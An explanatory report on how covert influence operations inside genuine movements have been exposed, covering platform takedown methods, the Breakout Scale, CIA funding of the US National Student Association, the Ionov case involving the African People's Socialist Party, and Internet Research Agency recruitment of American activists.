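# How covert campaigns inside real movements were exposed, and which warning signs survive AI

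## Covert campaigns, front groups and the signals that expose them

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, politicians, commercial firms and fringe political groups all run them. Concealment separates an influence operation from a lobbying drive or a state broadcaster, though not every definition includes it. Facebook's 2021 *Threat Report* defines influence operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal", which would also cover much open propaganda. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) adds the condition that the effort must rely at least partly on covert activity.

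A campaign's operator is whoever secretly runs it. A persona is an invented person whose name the operator uses to write posts, pitch articles or deal with other people. Some operations are little more than personas reposting one another to almost no audience. Others practise co-option, which means using a genuine movement's people, events or grievances for a hidden sponsor's ends.

The easiest way to run a covert campaign inside a real movement is to pose as a member. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to pose as ordinary Americans in a real dispute over data centres. The invented Americans complained that the centres were pushing up electricity bills.

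Recruiting the movement's own members takes more work. Facebook (2018) found that the fake administrators of an American protest Page got the administrators of five legitimate Pages to co-host a demonstration with them that year. The legitimate Pages' administrators were unwitting participants, meaning real people who work for or with a campaign without knowing who runs it.

An operator can also run a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent while a hidden sponsor funds or directs it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a recent example, the Social Research Center, ostensibly a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operators appear to have controlled this front group through a fabricated persona, while its local employees did their research in good faith.

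A fake member needs a fake account, which a platform can find. A recruited activist is harder to detect because the account and its history are genuine and the activist's opinions predate the campaign. Facebook's investigators expected operators to favor this approach, using "witting and unwitting people" to blur the line between domestic debate and manipulation, as Carrier Management (2021) reported.

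### How a takedown comes about

Much of the public record on recent operations consists of takedown reports, in which a platform or an AI company describes a network it removed and how it linked the accounts. Facebook calls the offence coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts working together while misleading people about who they are. The company introduced the term in July 2018, when it removed the network behind the co-hosted demonstration. Because it published its findings while it was still investigating, the steps of the investigation are unusually easy to follow.

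Facebook was following thousands of leads, some left over from its 2017 investigation of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. This case began with a lead that linked the agency to a Page named "Resisters". An agency account that Facebook had disabled in 2017 had shared one of the Page's events, and an agency account had been one of the Page's administrators for seven minutes.

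The investigators expanded their search from there, and about two weeks after identifying the first of the accounts they had found eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. Outside researchers trace networks in a similar way with less data. In a collection of investigators' essays that Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022) introduced for the Carnegie Endowment, Elise Thomas suggests checking the friends, followers and amplifiers of known accounts and searching for the same content elsewhere. To find out who is behind a network, Thomas uses domain records, tracking codes and file metadata.

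Attribution, the step of naming who is responsible, is harder. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, split it into two jobs: finding the group that actually ran the accounts, and tying that group to a real-world sponsor. Stamos listed four kinds of evidence:

- Political motive, which Facebook declined to judge in public because it lacked an intelligence agency's intercepts and human sources.
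- Coordination between actors. Two groups that share a secret, such as stolen data nobody has yet published, are much more likely to be connected than two groups that interact on an open forum.
- Technique. A familiar method can point to a known group, but anyone can copy a method that the press has written up.
- Technical forensics, meaning the traces an operator leaves in software and networks. Facebook was readiest to name a culprit when these were strong.

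The links to the Internet Research Agency were genuine, but in July 2018 they were not strong enough for Facebook to name who was responsible, because it had also seen authentic political groups interact with the agency's material. That caution looks sensible, since Twitter had to change its attribution of 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela in February 2019. François and douek (2021) note in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that an independent researcher had spotted the inconsistency.

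A platform can remove a covert campaign before it knows who is behind it. Facebook gave its findings to law enforcement, Congress, other technology companies and a research group at the Atlantic Council, then took everything down on the morning of 31 July and published the findings the same day. It also began telling about 2,600 users who had shown interest in the demonstration what had happened. But by 2021, François and douek found, no major platform routinely notified people who had interacted with an operation.

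Finished reports tend to blur the lead that first made someone look with the evidence that later confirmed it, and outsiders need to keep the two apart. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in the Carnegie collection, recalls analysing 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state in 2019. The accounts listed many different locations, but they posted during working hours in Beijing. Twitter had already found the accounts and released the data, so this pattern confirmed an existing suspicion, though it is easy to misremember it as what exposed the network. Confirming evidence is useful, but it can't uncover a network that nobody has a reason to examine. Whether a warning sign will remain useful against fluent AI text therefore depends a great deal on whether it can prompt an investigation in the first place.

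### Six families of signal

The clues themselves fall into six families.

- A content signal is a clue in the text or images. One video from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, went out in November 2020 under a headline with most of the spaces missing.
- A coordination signal is a clue in how accounts act together. Accounts that had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment switched, all together, to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests.
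- An infrastructure signal lies in accounts, devices, logins, administrators, domains or hosting. Some of the 2019 accounts connected to Twitter from unblocked addresses in mainland China, where the government blocks Twitter for ordinary users.
- A money signal shows who pays, through which channel and in which currency. Wallis's colleague Albert Zhang traced a set of YouTube channels to a company in Xinjiang and then found tender documents tying that company to the regional government.
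- A human-source signal is a tip or testimony from an insider, a journalist, a researcher or an agency. Google has credited the FBI with leads.
- An operator record is a plan, work report or prompt in which operators describe their own campaign. The operators in the data-centre case asked ChatGPT to polish reports on how they built credible accounts.

Nobody sees all six. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, observe that platforms have a more consistent view of infrastructure and outside researchers of behaviour across many sites, though each sometimes catches what the other would normally see. AI companies can now also read what an operator typed, but their view is partial too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators seldom keep to one platform and may use several AI models.

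Every family of signals can also produce false positives, in which an investigator wrongly flags a genuine account or group as part of a campaign. The risk is greatest where operators and sincere activists share a cause. Content is especially unreliable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes Facebook's position that content "isn't a reliable signal" of membership in an operation, because operators reuse real people's posts and real people share operators' memes.

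Coordinated posting is not a much more reliable signal. Three Twitter investigators, Patrick Conlon, William Nuland and Kanishk Karan, describe in the Carnegie collection how identical text spreads through both fake accounts and real users. Once influential users or genuine activists join in, they write, it becomes far harder to tell an operation from "truly held beliefs at scale". In Venezuela, ordinary citizens have earned rewards for posting pro-government messages from their real accounts. Thomas adds that a crisis brings many new and barely used accounts onto a platform, which an investigator can easily mistake for a dormant network becoming active.

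### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can find an operation without knowing whether it mattered. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, proposed a way to compare them in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 and refined it in the Carnegie collection. The scale compares operations by how many communities see their content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a news source, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readers. Platforms include social media, newspapers and celebrities' public statements.

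| Category | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Automated accounts that repost each other and that no outsider reposts |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
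| Three | Several platforms, with several communities on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its material |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets by Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other figure with a large following amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, unveiling leaks that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
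| Six | The operation causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that Indian Chronicles, a fifteen-year operation, had run |

A claim can reach Category Four when a newspaper carries it to new readers, even if the newspaper doesn't endorse it. Category Five ranks higher because a candidate's remark sets off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star reaches people who may follow no news at all. Category Six includes calling two hostile groups to protest at the same place and time, but not making a vague threat. The 2020 version also included any call for violence.

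An operation can skip categories. Secondary Infektion jumped from Two to Five in the weeks before a general election. Nimmo therefore advises rating individual moments in a long campaign. Spamouflage, for example, mostly stayed at Two but reached Five when Venezuela's foreign minister reposted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. The rating also helps investigators decide how to disclose an operation. An investigator who finds a Category Three operation may do better to tell the platforms quietly, since a news story could itself push the campaign to Four.

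The scale measures exposure, and Nimmo says explicitly that it gauges only potential impact. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues for a stricter definition of influence as a change in behaviour measured against what would probably have happened anyway, a standard few takedown reports could meet.

The scale can underrate campaigns inside real movements. A persona who spends a year winning the trust of one local organiser may never produce a viral post, and would score near the bottom until something visible happened. Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, made a similar point in April 2025 when it called for measures of relationship building and community integration to supplement the scale; the 2026 toolkit paper takes up that call. The ratings are still useful for rough comparison. In June 2026 OpenAI put a Chinese campaign against American tariffs and technology policy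 at Category One. The operation behind the Social Research Center reached Category Five, the first at that level the company had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### The limits of takedown reports

Takedown reports cover only the operations that someone detected. Because nobody knows how many went undetected, a rise in takedowns may mean more operations, better detection or a change in what a company counts.

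By the end of August 2021, according to François and douek, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three. Each company counted something different, so these totals don't show where operators were most active. Twitter's archive included only campaigns the company could tie to a state. Facebook disclosed domestic American campaigns that Google and Twitter never did, even when the same campaign had run on several platforms. Spamouflage appeared in Google's and Twitter's disclosures but not in Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A company that classifies a network as "spam" doesn't have to describe it at all.

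Companies have reasons both to disclose covert campaigns and to keep quiet about them. A company under political pressure gains by showing how many operations it has removed. But disclosure can also bring criticism for not acting sooner, as it did for Facebook and Twitter over a network linked to the American group Turning Point USA. Google disclosed nothing about the network and drew no criticism. Sometimes the company has a more direct stake, as in OpenAI's June 2026 report, which covers campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself.

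Tips can come from interested parties too. The French government emailed Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa while individuals associated with the French military were also running a covert network there. Some operators want to be caught. Around the 2018 US midterms, the Internet Research Agency publicly boasted that it controlled the vote, apparently so that others would report the claim.

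Companies also hold back their methods, with good reason, since operators read the reports. Reddit said in 2018 that it was wary of revealing too much during an investigation, and Facebook expected the Internet Research Agency to change its habits once the company had named it. This makes it harder for outsiders to learn how detection works, because reports may omit the first lead. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes the operators' work reports, reposting patterns and reused images in some detail, but omits what first drew the company's attention to the accounts.

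The definitions also bias the record, because platforms originally defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour by the use of fake accounts. They have since extended their policies to authentic accounts that help coordinate the fake ones, but most of what they had disclosed by 2021 was still fake. Takedown reports therefore probably overrepresent operations that pose as activists, compared with those that recruit or pay real ones. A secretly funded organisation with real members and genuine accounts may give a platform nothing to remove, and evidence about it has to come from people or records outside the platform.

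## Real organisations funded in secret: the US National Student Association and the African People's Socialist Party

The best-documented organisation of this kind is the US National Student Association, which student leaders founded in 1947 as a federation of college student governments. At its peak in 1960, more than 400 colleges belonged to it. It campaigned against segregation and later against the Vietnam War, and it helped create the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a leading civil rights group. For about fifteen years, the CIA secretly paid for most of its work abroad.

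The CIA wanted a rival to the International Union of Students, a communist-controlled worldwide body. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), a once-secret history written for the CIA, describes an early payment in 1950, when the Association needed fares for a delegation to Prague. Fred Houghteling, its executive secretary, recalled that three men drove him to an isolated spot outside Madison, Wisconsin, and told him the government would pay. The money, reportedly $10,000 to $12,000, would be made to look as if it came from two wealthy philanthropists. Houghteling then went to Chicago with a colleague who knew nothing about the arrangement and formally asked the two philanthropists for the money.

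The Association's officers wanted money badly. *Karen M. Paget's "Patriotic Betrayal"* (The Page 99 Test, 2015) reproduces a passage in which Avrea Ingram, the vice president for international affairs, tells a friend in November 1951 that he has found an angel, or financial backer.

From then on, some people in the Association knew about the CIA's role and others didn't. The agency called those who knew "witting". Ramparts' *National Student Association and The CIA* (1967), the magazine article that exposed the arrangement, describes how someone became witting. A new international officer who had passed a security check went to lunch with a colleague and a former officer of the Association who by then worked for the CIA. The newcomer signed an oath of secrecy and was then told that the CIA was funding the Association. Almost everyone else, including the staff who ran the domestic programmes,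 took part unwittingly, as did the employees of a Russian operation in Ghana in 2020.

### The pass-through foundations

To hide its role, the CIA paid the Association through paper funds, often with only a lawyer's address. These funds gave money to charitable foundations, which then made grants to the Association. Some of these foundations were otherwise genuine charities. The president of one in New England told Ramparts that two CIA men had visited in 1965, looked over the list of groups it supported and offered to help fund some of them. The foundation's board refused by four votes to one.

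Part of this network became public in 1964. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, was investigating the use of foundations to avoid tax, and the Internal Revenue Service told him in confidence that the J. M. Kaplan Fund had ties to the CIA. According to the CIA's history, Patman asked the agency for a briefing and lost patience when it did not give him all the details it had promised. On 31 August he announced in open session that the Kaplan Fund had been a CIA conduit, and named eight other funds that had paid into it. CIA and tax officials quickly persuaded him to say no more.

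Newspapers reported the disclosure, but it caused little trouble at the time, and Time's *Pandora's Cashbox* (1967) called the outcry two and a half years later "curiously belated". Patman had not mentioned the Association, which received its money further down the chain, but his list gave anyone who could read tax records a place to start. CIA officers then discovered that several foundations had filled in their tax forms wrongly, leaving the names of their secret donors in public files. The tax service restricted access to some of the files and promised to clean up others, but it was too late to hide the pattern. The CIA's history concludes that by the autumn of 1966 "every grant led to every other".

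### What Michael Wood added

Michael Wood, the Association's 23-year-old fundraiser, knew none of this. He was puzzled that his colleagues asked foundations for hundreds of thousands of dollars with short, careless proposals, and that the Association's president, Philip Sherburne, negotiated with those foundations without him. Wood threatened to resign. In March 1966 Sherburne took him to lunch and told him about the CIA funding, and said that others had judged Wood too politically unreliable to be told. In this and later conversations, Sherburne named five foundations that passed on the agency's money. Wood eventually took the story to Ramparts.

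The reporters used tax filings to connect Patman's list of funds, at the top of the chain, to Wood's list of foundations, at the bottom. The Independence Foundation, one of the five on Wood's list, took in $247,000 in 1962, including $100,000 from four of Patman's funds. Between 1962 and 1965 it gave the Association $256,493 for its international programmes. The foundation shared a Boston law firm's address with another foundation on Wood's list.

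The pattern was even clearer at the Sidney and Esther Rabb Foundation. Until 1963, its only income came from Rabb himself, and it made small grants to local charities. Then other funds began paying into it, and Ramparts found that it immediately paid out the same sums.

| Year | Paid into the Rabb Foundation | Paid out by the Rabb Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | $25,000 from the Price Fund | $25,000 to Operations and Policy Research |
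| 1963 | $15,000 from the Price Fund | $15,000 to the Fairfield Foundation |
| 1964 | $25,000 from the Tower Fund | $25,000 to the International Development Foundation |
| 1964 | $20,000 from the Appalachian Fund | $20,000 to the American Society of African Culture |
| 1964 | $6,000 from the Price Fund | $6,000 to the National Student Association |

For two of the foundations, the records were not enough and Ramparts depended on Wood. The first, the Foundation for Youth and Student Affairs, was the Association's main funder and gave it $292,753 in the year to October 1966. It had a proper office, a full-time staff and a respectable board, and Ramparts traced no payment to it from Patman's funds. The second, the San Jacinto Foundation in Houston, had filed nothing with the tax service's district office or the state of Texas. The magazine also put the story to the Association's officers at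 the time, who begged the editors not to publish but did not deny that the relationship had existed.

The Spectator (1967) called Wood the "chief instrument" of the exposure, which seems fair, though he may only have hastened it. In May 1966 *The Nation* had already suggested that the American Friends of the Middle East, another CIA client, had ties to the agency. An internal CIA report that October warned that the whole story might come out the following week or month. Wood's main contribution was to tell reporters which organisation to look at and to give them a witness when they ran out of documents.

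After Ramparts showed how to expose CIA funding, other reporters could do the same without an insider like Michael Wood in every organisation, as the basic materials had been public since 1964. CounterPunch's *Fragments of Sol Chaneles' Lost Manuscript on CIA Book Publishing Operations* (2020) recounts how reporters copied the method and within months published dozens of stories about CIA money in trade unions, publishers and professional associations.

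### Did the CIA run the students?

Historians still disagree about how much control the money bought. Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's early political warfare, wanted a "mighty Wurlitzer", a theatre organ that would play whatever music America wanted, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Mighty Wurlitzer*. Hugh Wilford used the phrase as the title of his history of the CIA's front groups but rejected much of what it implies. He argues that the groups had purposes of their own, took the money because it served them and did not always do what the agency wanted. The CIA's review of *The Mighty Wurlitzer* quotes his aim of telling "both sides of the story, the groups' as well as the CIA's".

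Karen Paget, one of the insiders, gives the agency a much larger role in *Patriotic Betrayal*. According to Kirkus Reviews, the CIA swore her to silence in 1965, and she argues that it "infiltrated and ultimately directed" the Association. She uses archives and more than 150 interviews to argue that Ramparts uncovered only a small part of the operation. Wilford still called the book "extremely valuable as a case study" (America Reads, 2015), so the two may differ more in emphasis than over the facts.

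Considerable evidence supports Wilford's view. The CIA officers who dealt with the students were often former student leaders themselves, and the CIA's *The Secret Alliance*, Warner's chapter on the Association, reports that they had a standing joke about "who co-opted whom?" One former officer of the Association said they had thought the Association was running the CIA. Warner also found that the agency rarely intervened in the Association's political debates, and did so only in minor ways, when it feared a split or a takeover by extremists. The Daily Beast's *Was I a CIA Spy*, by a former participant, says the money didn't stop the Association from opposing official policy on apartheid, nuclear testing and Vietnam.

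But the CIA resisted when Sherburne, during his year as president, demanded full control of the international programmes it was paying for. When he cabled the Soviet student union to propose a meeting in Moscow, the agency reprimanded him, saying Soviet intelligence would take the message for a change in American policy. Grants that had always arrived on time began to arrive late. Foundations had quietly paid off the Association's earlier deficits, including one of about $70,000, but nobody covered the $35,000 shortfall at the end of his term.

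The CIA also influenced who rose to the top. A funder that can influence the choice of an organisation's international staff seldom needs to tell them what to say. The annual congress never elected the Association's overseas representatives, and Independence Foundation grants paid for a yearly seminar that trained future international officers. According to the CIA's history, Tom Hayden, later a leader of the radical group Students for a Democratic Society, failed to get into the seminar.

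Wilford's account therefore fits the Association's domestic politics better, and Paget's fits its work abroad. Warner adds in the introduction to the history that a subsidy changes even willing partners. The Association existed before the CIA found it, but it had hesitated for years to lead a breakaway from the communist-run student union, and the agency's money and contacts pushed it towards one.

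### Ionov and the African People's Socialist Party

The second case involved much less money, and the organisation's leaders knew more about their sponsor. Omali Yeshitela founded the African People's Socialist Party in 1972 and still chairs it. The party, based in St. Petersburg, Florida, campaigns against colonialism and for reparations to Black people. In May 2015 Aleksandr Ionov, the Moscow-based head of the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia, invited the party's members on an all-expenses-paid trip to Russia, and Yeshitela went.

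American prosecutors first charged Ionov in July 2022. JURIST's *DOJ charges US citizens, Russian intelligence officers with conspiracy* (2023) summarises the allegations that Ionov had recruited members of American political groups, funded the groups, sometimes directed their activities and reported on them to the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency. According to CyberScoop, the groups included Yeshitela's party, the Black Hammer group in Georgia and a political group in California.

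In April 2023 a new indictment added two FSB officers, Yegor Popov and Aleksei Sukhodolov, and four Americans: Yeshitela, fellow party members Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel, and Augustus Romain, who had left the party in 2018 and founded Black Hammer. The indictment also alleged interference in a 2019 local election in St. Petersburg. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Russian Intelligence Officers Charged* quotes Popov calling the election "our election campaign" and Ionov referring to the "candidate whom we supervise". That allegation drew much of the attention in 2023, but the later appeal ruling relied on other evidence.

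In *United States of America versus Augustus C. Romain, Jr.*, Chief Judge William Pryor (2026) sets out that evidence and lists cash payments to the party totalling only $7,500. Ionov gave $500 to a reparations appeal in July 2015. In January 2016 he pledged $12,000 for a four-city protest tour accusing the United States of genocide against Black people, but sent only $7,000. He also paid for Yeshitela's travel to Moscow and, in 2022, for flights and hotels for Romain's group.

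The messages showed who was directing whom more clearly than the payments did. In 2015 Ionov told Hess that he needed a petition to the United Nations on the genocide of African people, and that his movement could only be a supporter because "we're not exactly black to demand it for ourselves". In 2016 he asked the party to publish two articles about Russians detained in America, and a colleague asked for a statement backing Russia's Olympic team. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he asked Yeshitela for an official statement of support and then for protests against Facebook's parent company, Meta. The party complied each time. Romain also agreed to protest at Meta, and Ionov sent him banners to print and asked for plenty of photographs to use in the Russian media.

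FBI agents took these exchanges from the defendants' and Ionov's iCloud accounts. Ionov had also kept a record of the operation in his account, including chats in which he reported on the party to Popov and Sukhodolov, evidence that Popov had supplied the money for the party, and a certificate of merit from the FSB. The ruling doesn't explain what first led investigators to Ionov.

Yeshitela knew at least that the Russian state was involved. After a conference in Moscow in 2015, he told party members that Ionov's movement was clearly an "instrument of Russian government" and added, "This does not disturb us." When the defendants argued that Ionov's chats with the FSB officers were the only evidence of a link to the Russian government, Pryor pointed to Yeshitela's remark.

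### Allies or agents?

The prosecutors relied on section 951 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. In September 2024 a jury in Tampa found Yeshitela, Hess and Nevel not guilty of that offence but convicted them, along with Romain, of conspiring to commit it. The verdicts are legally consistent, although the defendants call them contradictory. Conspiracy requires an agreement and at least one act to advance it, whether or not anyone commits the intended crime.

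Romain received five years' probation and the three party members three years each. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Political activists seek landmark free speech ruling in novel case* (2026) reports that the sentences also included community service. Ionov and the two FSB officers remain at large.

All four Americans appealed on free-speech grounds. *Fed court to decide landmark First Amendment case* (The Burning Spear, 2026) gives the party's side in its own newspaper. The defendants' lawyer, Leonard Goodman, told the appeals court that the government had never before used section 951 to target speech directly. He argued that nobody had accused them of spying or damaging property, only of spreading pro-Russian opinions. Washington think tanks take millions of dollars from American allies, and prosecutors leave them alone.

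The government replied that the law punishes people for secretly acting as foreign agents, not for their opinions. A magistrate judge, the trial judge and then the appeals court all accepted this argument. On 5 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions. Pryor agreed that the indictment "necessarily implicated speech", but held that section 951 applies to anyone acting for any foreign government, whatever the message. An agent who notifies the attorney general can then say anything. At the hearing Pryor had suggested that someone secretly acting for Israel and calling for an attack on Iran would break the same law, even if the US government supported the attack.

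This is a strong answer to the claim that the law itself singles out a viewpoint, but a weaker one to Goodman's complaint about which unregistered agents the government chooses to prosecute.

It is harder to decide when an ally becomes an agent. The defendants said they had merely been willing to do what Ionov asked because they already agreed with him. Pryor interpreted "direction" as guidance, which is looser than an employer's control over an employee, and held that a jury could find it in the fact that the party regularly carried out Ionov's requests. On this view, the defendants' shared beliefs with Ionov explain why they joined the conspiracy. Prosecutors also did not have to show that the defendants knew about the duty to notify.

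A court reviewing a conviction has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so the ruling doesn't establish that the allies' version was false. A not-guilty verdict doesn't come with reasons, so The Burning Spear overstates the verdict when it says the jury accepted that Yeshitela's opinions were his own. Before the ruling, Goodman said that if the defendants lost, they would ask for a rehearing and, if that failed, go to the Supreme Court.

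The loose reading of "direction" matters more to other movements than the outcome for these four. A group that takes a foreign government's money but does nothing the government asks is in a different position from one that keeps agreeing to its requests, but the two groups' public statements could be identical.

### What their publications could not reveal

Anyone searching the Association's resolutions for government influence would probably have concluded there was none. The Association condemned the escalation in Vietnam in 1965 and called for an end to the draft in 1966. The CIA had reason to tolerate these positions, because foreign students would only trust a body that looked independent. Warner quotes an earlier internal history: "the public exhibition of unorthodox views was a potent weapon" against communist uniformity.

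Yeshitela's party published what its sponsor wanted, but its past views made that unremarkable. The Burning Spear has appeared for 58 years, and the defence said it showed a consistent anti-colonial outlook. Fortune (2023) reported that Yeshitela called the invasion of Ukraine a "defensive war", which a long-standing opponent of American foreign policy might well have said unprompted. The statement about the Olympic team looks odder and might have made a careful reader curious, but that reader could not have learned from it about Ionov's request, let alone about Popov.

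Members of Students for a Democratic Society read the Association's annual reports and said publicly that, judging by its finances, it must be taking covert government money. Ramparts thought the Association's overseas representatives behaved more like diplomats than students. Yeshitela's relationship with Ionov was partly public, since the press covered the Moscow conference and Ionov appeared on Yeshitela's YouTube broadcast, but the payments and requests were hidden.

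Both organisations wrote in their members' own words, so there were no language errors or copied phrases to find. Within weeks of the Ramparts article on the National Student Association, William Ryan, a New York congressman, proposed in *Control of the CIA* (Ryan, 1967) that every tax-exempt organisation publish an annual list of the sources of all its income. An organisation that wilfully failed to file or lied would lose its exemption.

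## Russian accounts among American activists, 2016 to 2018

The Internet Research Agency invented American groups online, built up their followings and then recruited real Americans to do things that its employees in St. Petersburg couldn't, such as turn up at a rally. The National Student Association and the African People's Socialist Party, by contrast, had members long before a secret sponsor found them.

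According to the Russian business magazine RBC, whose investigation Talking Points Memo summarised in October 2017, the agency first tried this in spring 2015, when it used Facebook to promise a free hot dog to anyone who came to a particular spot in Times Square at a set time. It watched through public webcams as people came and got nothing. One employee remembered it as "simply a test of possibilities". The agency's American unit grew to 90 people at its peak and spent $2.3 million between June 2015 and August 2017. A source told RBC that about $80,000 went on local organisers' work, including flights, printing and equipment. Andrey Zakharov, one of the RBC reporters, estimated that up to 100 Americans helped organise events without knowing who was behind them.

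The agency needed groups that looked worth joining before it could recruit anyone. Justice Department prosecutors said in a February 2018 indictment that employees worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, consulted lists of US holidays and received feedback on whether their posts looked authentic. Managers told them to create "political intensity" by supporting radical groups and people unhappy with their social and economic situation. Blacktivist, a page that posed as part of the Black Lives Matter movement, gained more than 300,000 Facebook followers, according to CNN (2017). United Muslims of America had more than 328,000, according to PolitiFact.

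### Paid organisers and self-defence classes

BlackMattersUS presented itself as a news site about racism and police brutality. In May 2016, someone using the name Yan Big Davis wrote on its behalf to Micah White, a co-founder of Occupy Wall Street, to ask for an interview. White told BuzzFeed News for *These Americans Were Tricked Into Working For Russia* that the phone line sounded long-distance and the accent strange, and that he assumed he was speaking to an African man. Over the following months, Davis repeatedly asked White to promote events and prisoners' cases, but White ignored him.

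Conrad James, who runs a nonprofit in Raleigh, North Carolina, got much more involved. BlackMattersUS asked him to speak at a rally in September 2016, after police in Charlotte shot and killed Keith Lamont Scott, a Black man. When James learned that the rally had no organiser, he offered to run it. The page's manager put him in touch with a woman who called herself Stephanie Williamson, and she gave him a bank card to pay for microphones and speakers. The permits seemed to be in order. James organised a second, larger rally in October. BuzzFeed News could not find Williamson or establish whether the agency had deceived her too.

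A later front group, Black Fist, paid martial arts instructors to teach free self-defence classes in Black communities. Omowale Adewale, a trainer in Brooklyn, heard from "Taylor" on Instagram in January 2017 and spoke to him many times by phone. Taylor paid him $320 a month and asked for photos and videos, which Black Fist used to advertise. Taylor also asked for attendees' names and contact details, though Adewale doesn't believe he handed any over. Chuck Jefferson, who taught in Tampa for $100 a class, listened to voicemails from Adewale's phone for CNN and thought he recognised the caller.

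Nobody has established what the classes were for. CNN thought the agency was trying to stoke fear and collect contacts. *Who Are Your People?* (Tetreault, 2022) cites a journalist's guess that pictures of Black people learning to fight would help frighten white voters.

The agency recruited conservatives in much the same way. Its employees posed as American activists who could not attend in person, and many local groups supporting Donald Trump agreed to help run rallies across Florida on 20 August 2016. The agency paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. A member of a grassroots group in Texas also advised the employees to concentrate on "purple states", and they then used the phrase among themselves.

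The recruits noticed oddities. James remembered a white man who accompanied Williamson and never spoke or smiled. Adewale grew wary when his employers had trouble with Google Wallet and insisted on PayPal. He also said in Talking Points Memo's *Here's Why One Black Activist Thinks Russian Trolls Sought Him Out* that he was surprised people who wanted to pay for political action had so little interest in talking politics. But each oddity had an innocent explanation, and activists rarely have much money. Jefferson said that when someone pays you to do what you love, "it's hard to see it like a negative thing".

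The agency took outsourcing further in 2020, when it used staff in Ghana and freelance writers for a website called Peace Data.

### Two rallies in Houston

The agency staged its best-known event without a paid organiser, by advertising two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston at noon on 21 May 2016. Its page Heart of Texas, which promoted Texan secession, advertised a rally against the "Islamification of Texas", and its page United Muslims of America advertised one to "Save Islamic Knowledge". Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, later put the cost at $200 (The Texas Tribune, 2017). Nearly 15,000 people saw the advertisements.

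About ten people came to the anti-Islam rally, some with Confederate flags, and about 60 stood opposite them, according to Houston Press. The two sides shouted at each other, but there was no violence. A lawyer for the Islamic centre said at the time that no counter-protest was planned. On Nimmo's Breakout Scale, bringing two hostile groups together belongs in Category Six, the highest, although only about 70 people took part.

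The absence of anyone from Heart of Texas was a clue on the day of the protests. John Glenn, who covered them for the *Houston Chronicle*, could not find anyone from the group and said so in his article. One of the protesters also complained about it. Glenn had no reason to connect the absence with Russia, and understood it only after others exposed the page more than a year later.

### How the agency's work came to light

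Journalists had identified the agency's American operations by June 2015, according to the indictment, and its employees responded by deleting email accounts. The agency still approached White, James and Adewale over the next two years.

Technical clues were available while the recruiting was still going on. Someone created Black Fist's group on Meetup, a site for arranging local events, from a Russian internet address in February 2017. Meetup's staff noticed the address and reviewed the group several times, but let it stay because it broke no rules. In October 2017, the company told CNN that Russian political interference was "not a problem on Meetup". Twitter had a similar clue about @TEN_GOP, an account posing as Tennessee's Republicans. *#TrollTracker*, from the Atlantic Council's research lab, DFRLab, reports that an outside researcher found in 2017 that the account's recovery phone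 number began with Russia's dialling code.

The larger exposure began on 6 September 2017, when Facebook disclosed that Russians had bought political advertisements on its site. Some had paid in roubles. A week later Irina Kaverzina, an agency employee, wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues were covering their tracks. She added that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people".

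Reporters then connected the accounts to events and people. Business Insider was the first to report Heart of Texas's links to Russia, CNN exposed Blacktivist, and ThinkProgress identified BlackMattersUS. RBC uncovered the most, in October, because it had sources inside the agency. Its reporters interviewed former employees, read senior staff's messages and checked a list of more than 100 community pages and associated accounts with someone close to the leadership. They also phoned the Americans. James learned who had paid for his rallies when RBC contacted him.

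The February 2018 indictment added the agency's own records, including budgets, performance reports and reviews of employees' posts, and described how the agency had opened PayPal accounts with Americans' stolen identities. The Justice Department thanked Facebook, PayPal, Twitter and the internet company Oath for their cooperation. Prosecutors dated the agency's American rallies from about June 2016, a month after the Houston rally, but they confirmed some of reporters' findings. BuzzFeed News' *Federal Grand Jury In Special Counsel Probe Indicts Russian Troll Farm* notes that the indictment lists a "Charlotte Against Trump" rally to which BlackMattersUS had invited an activist.

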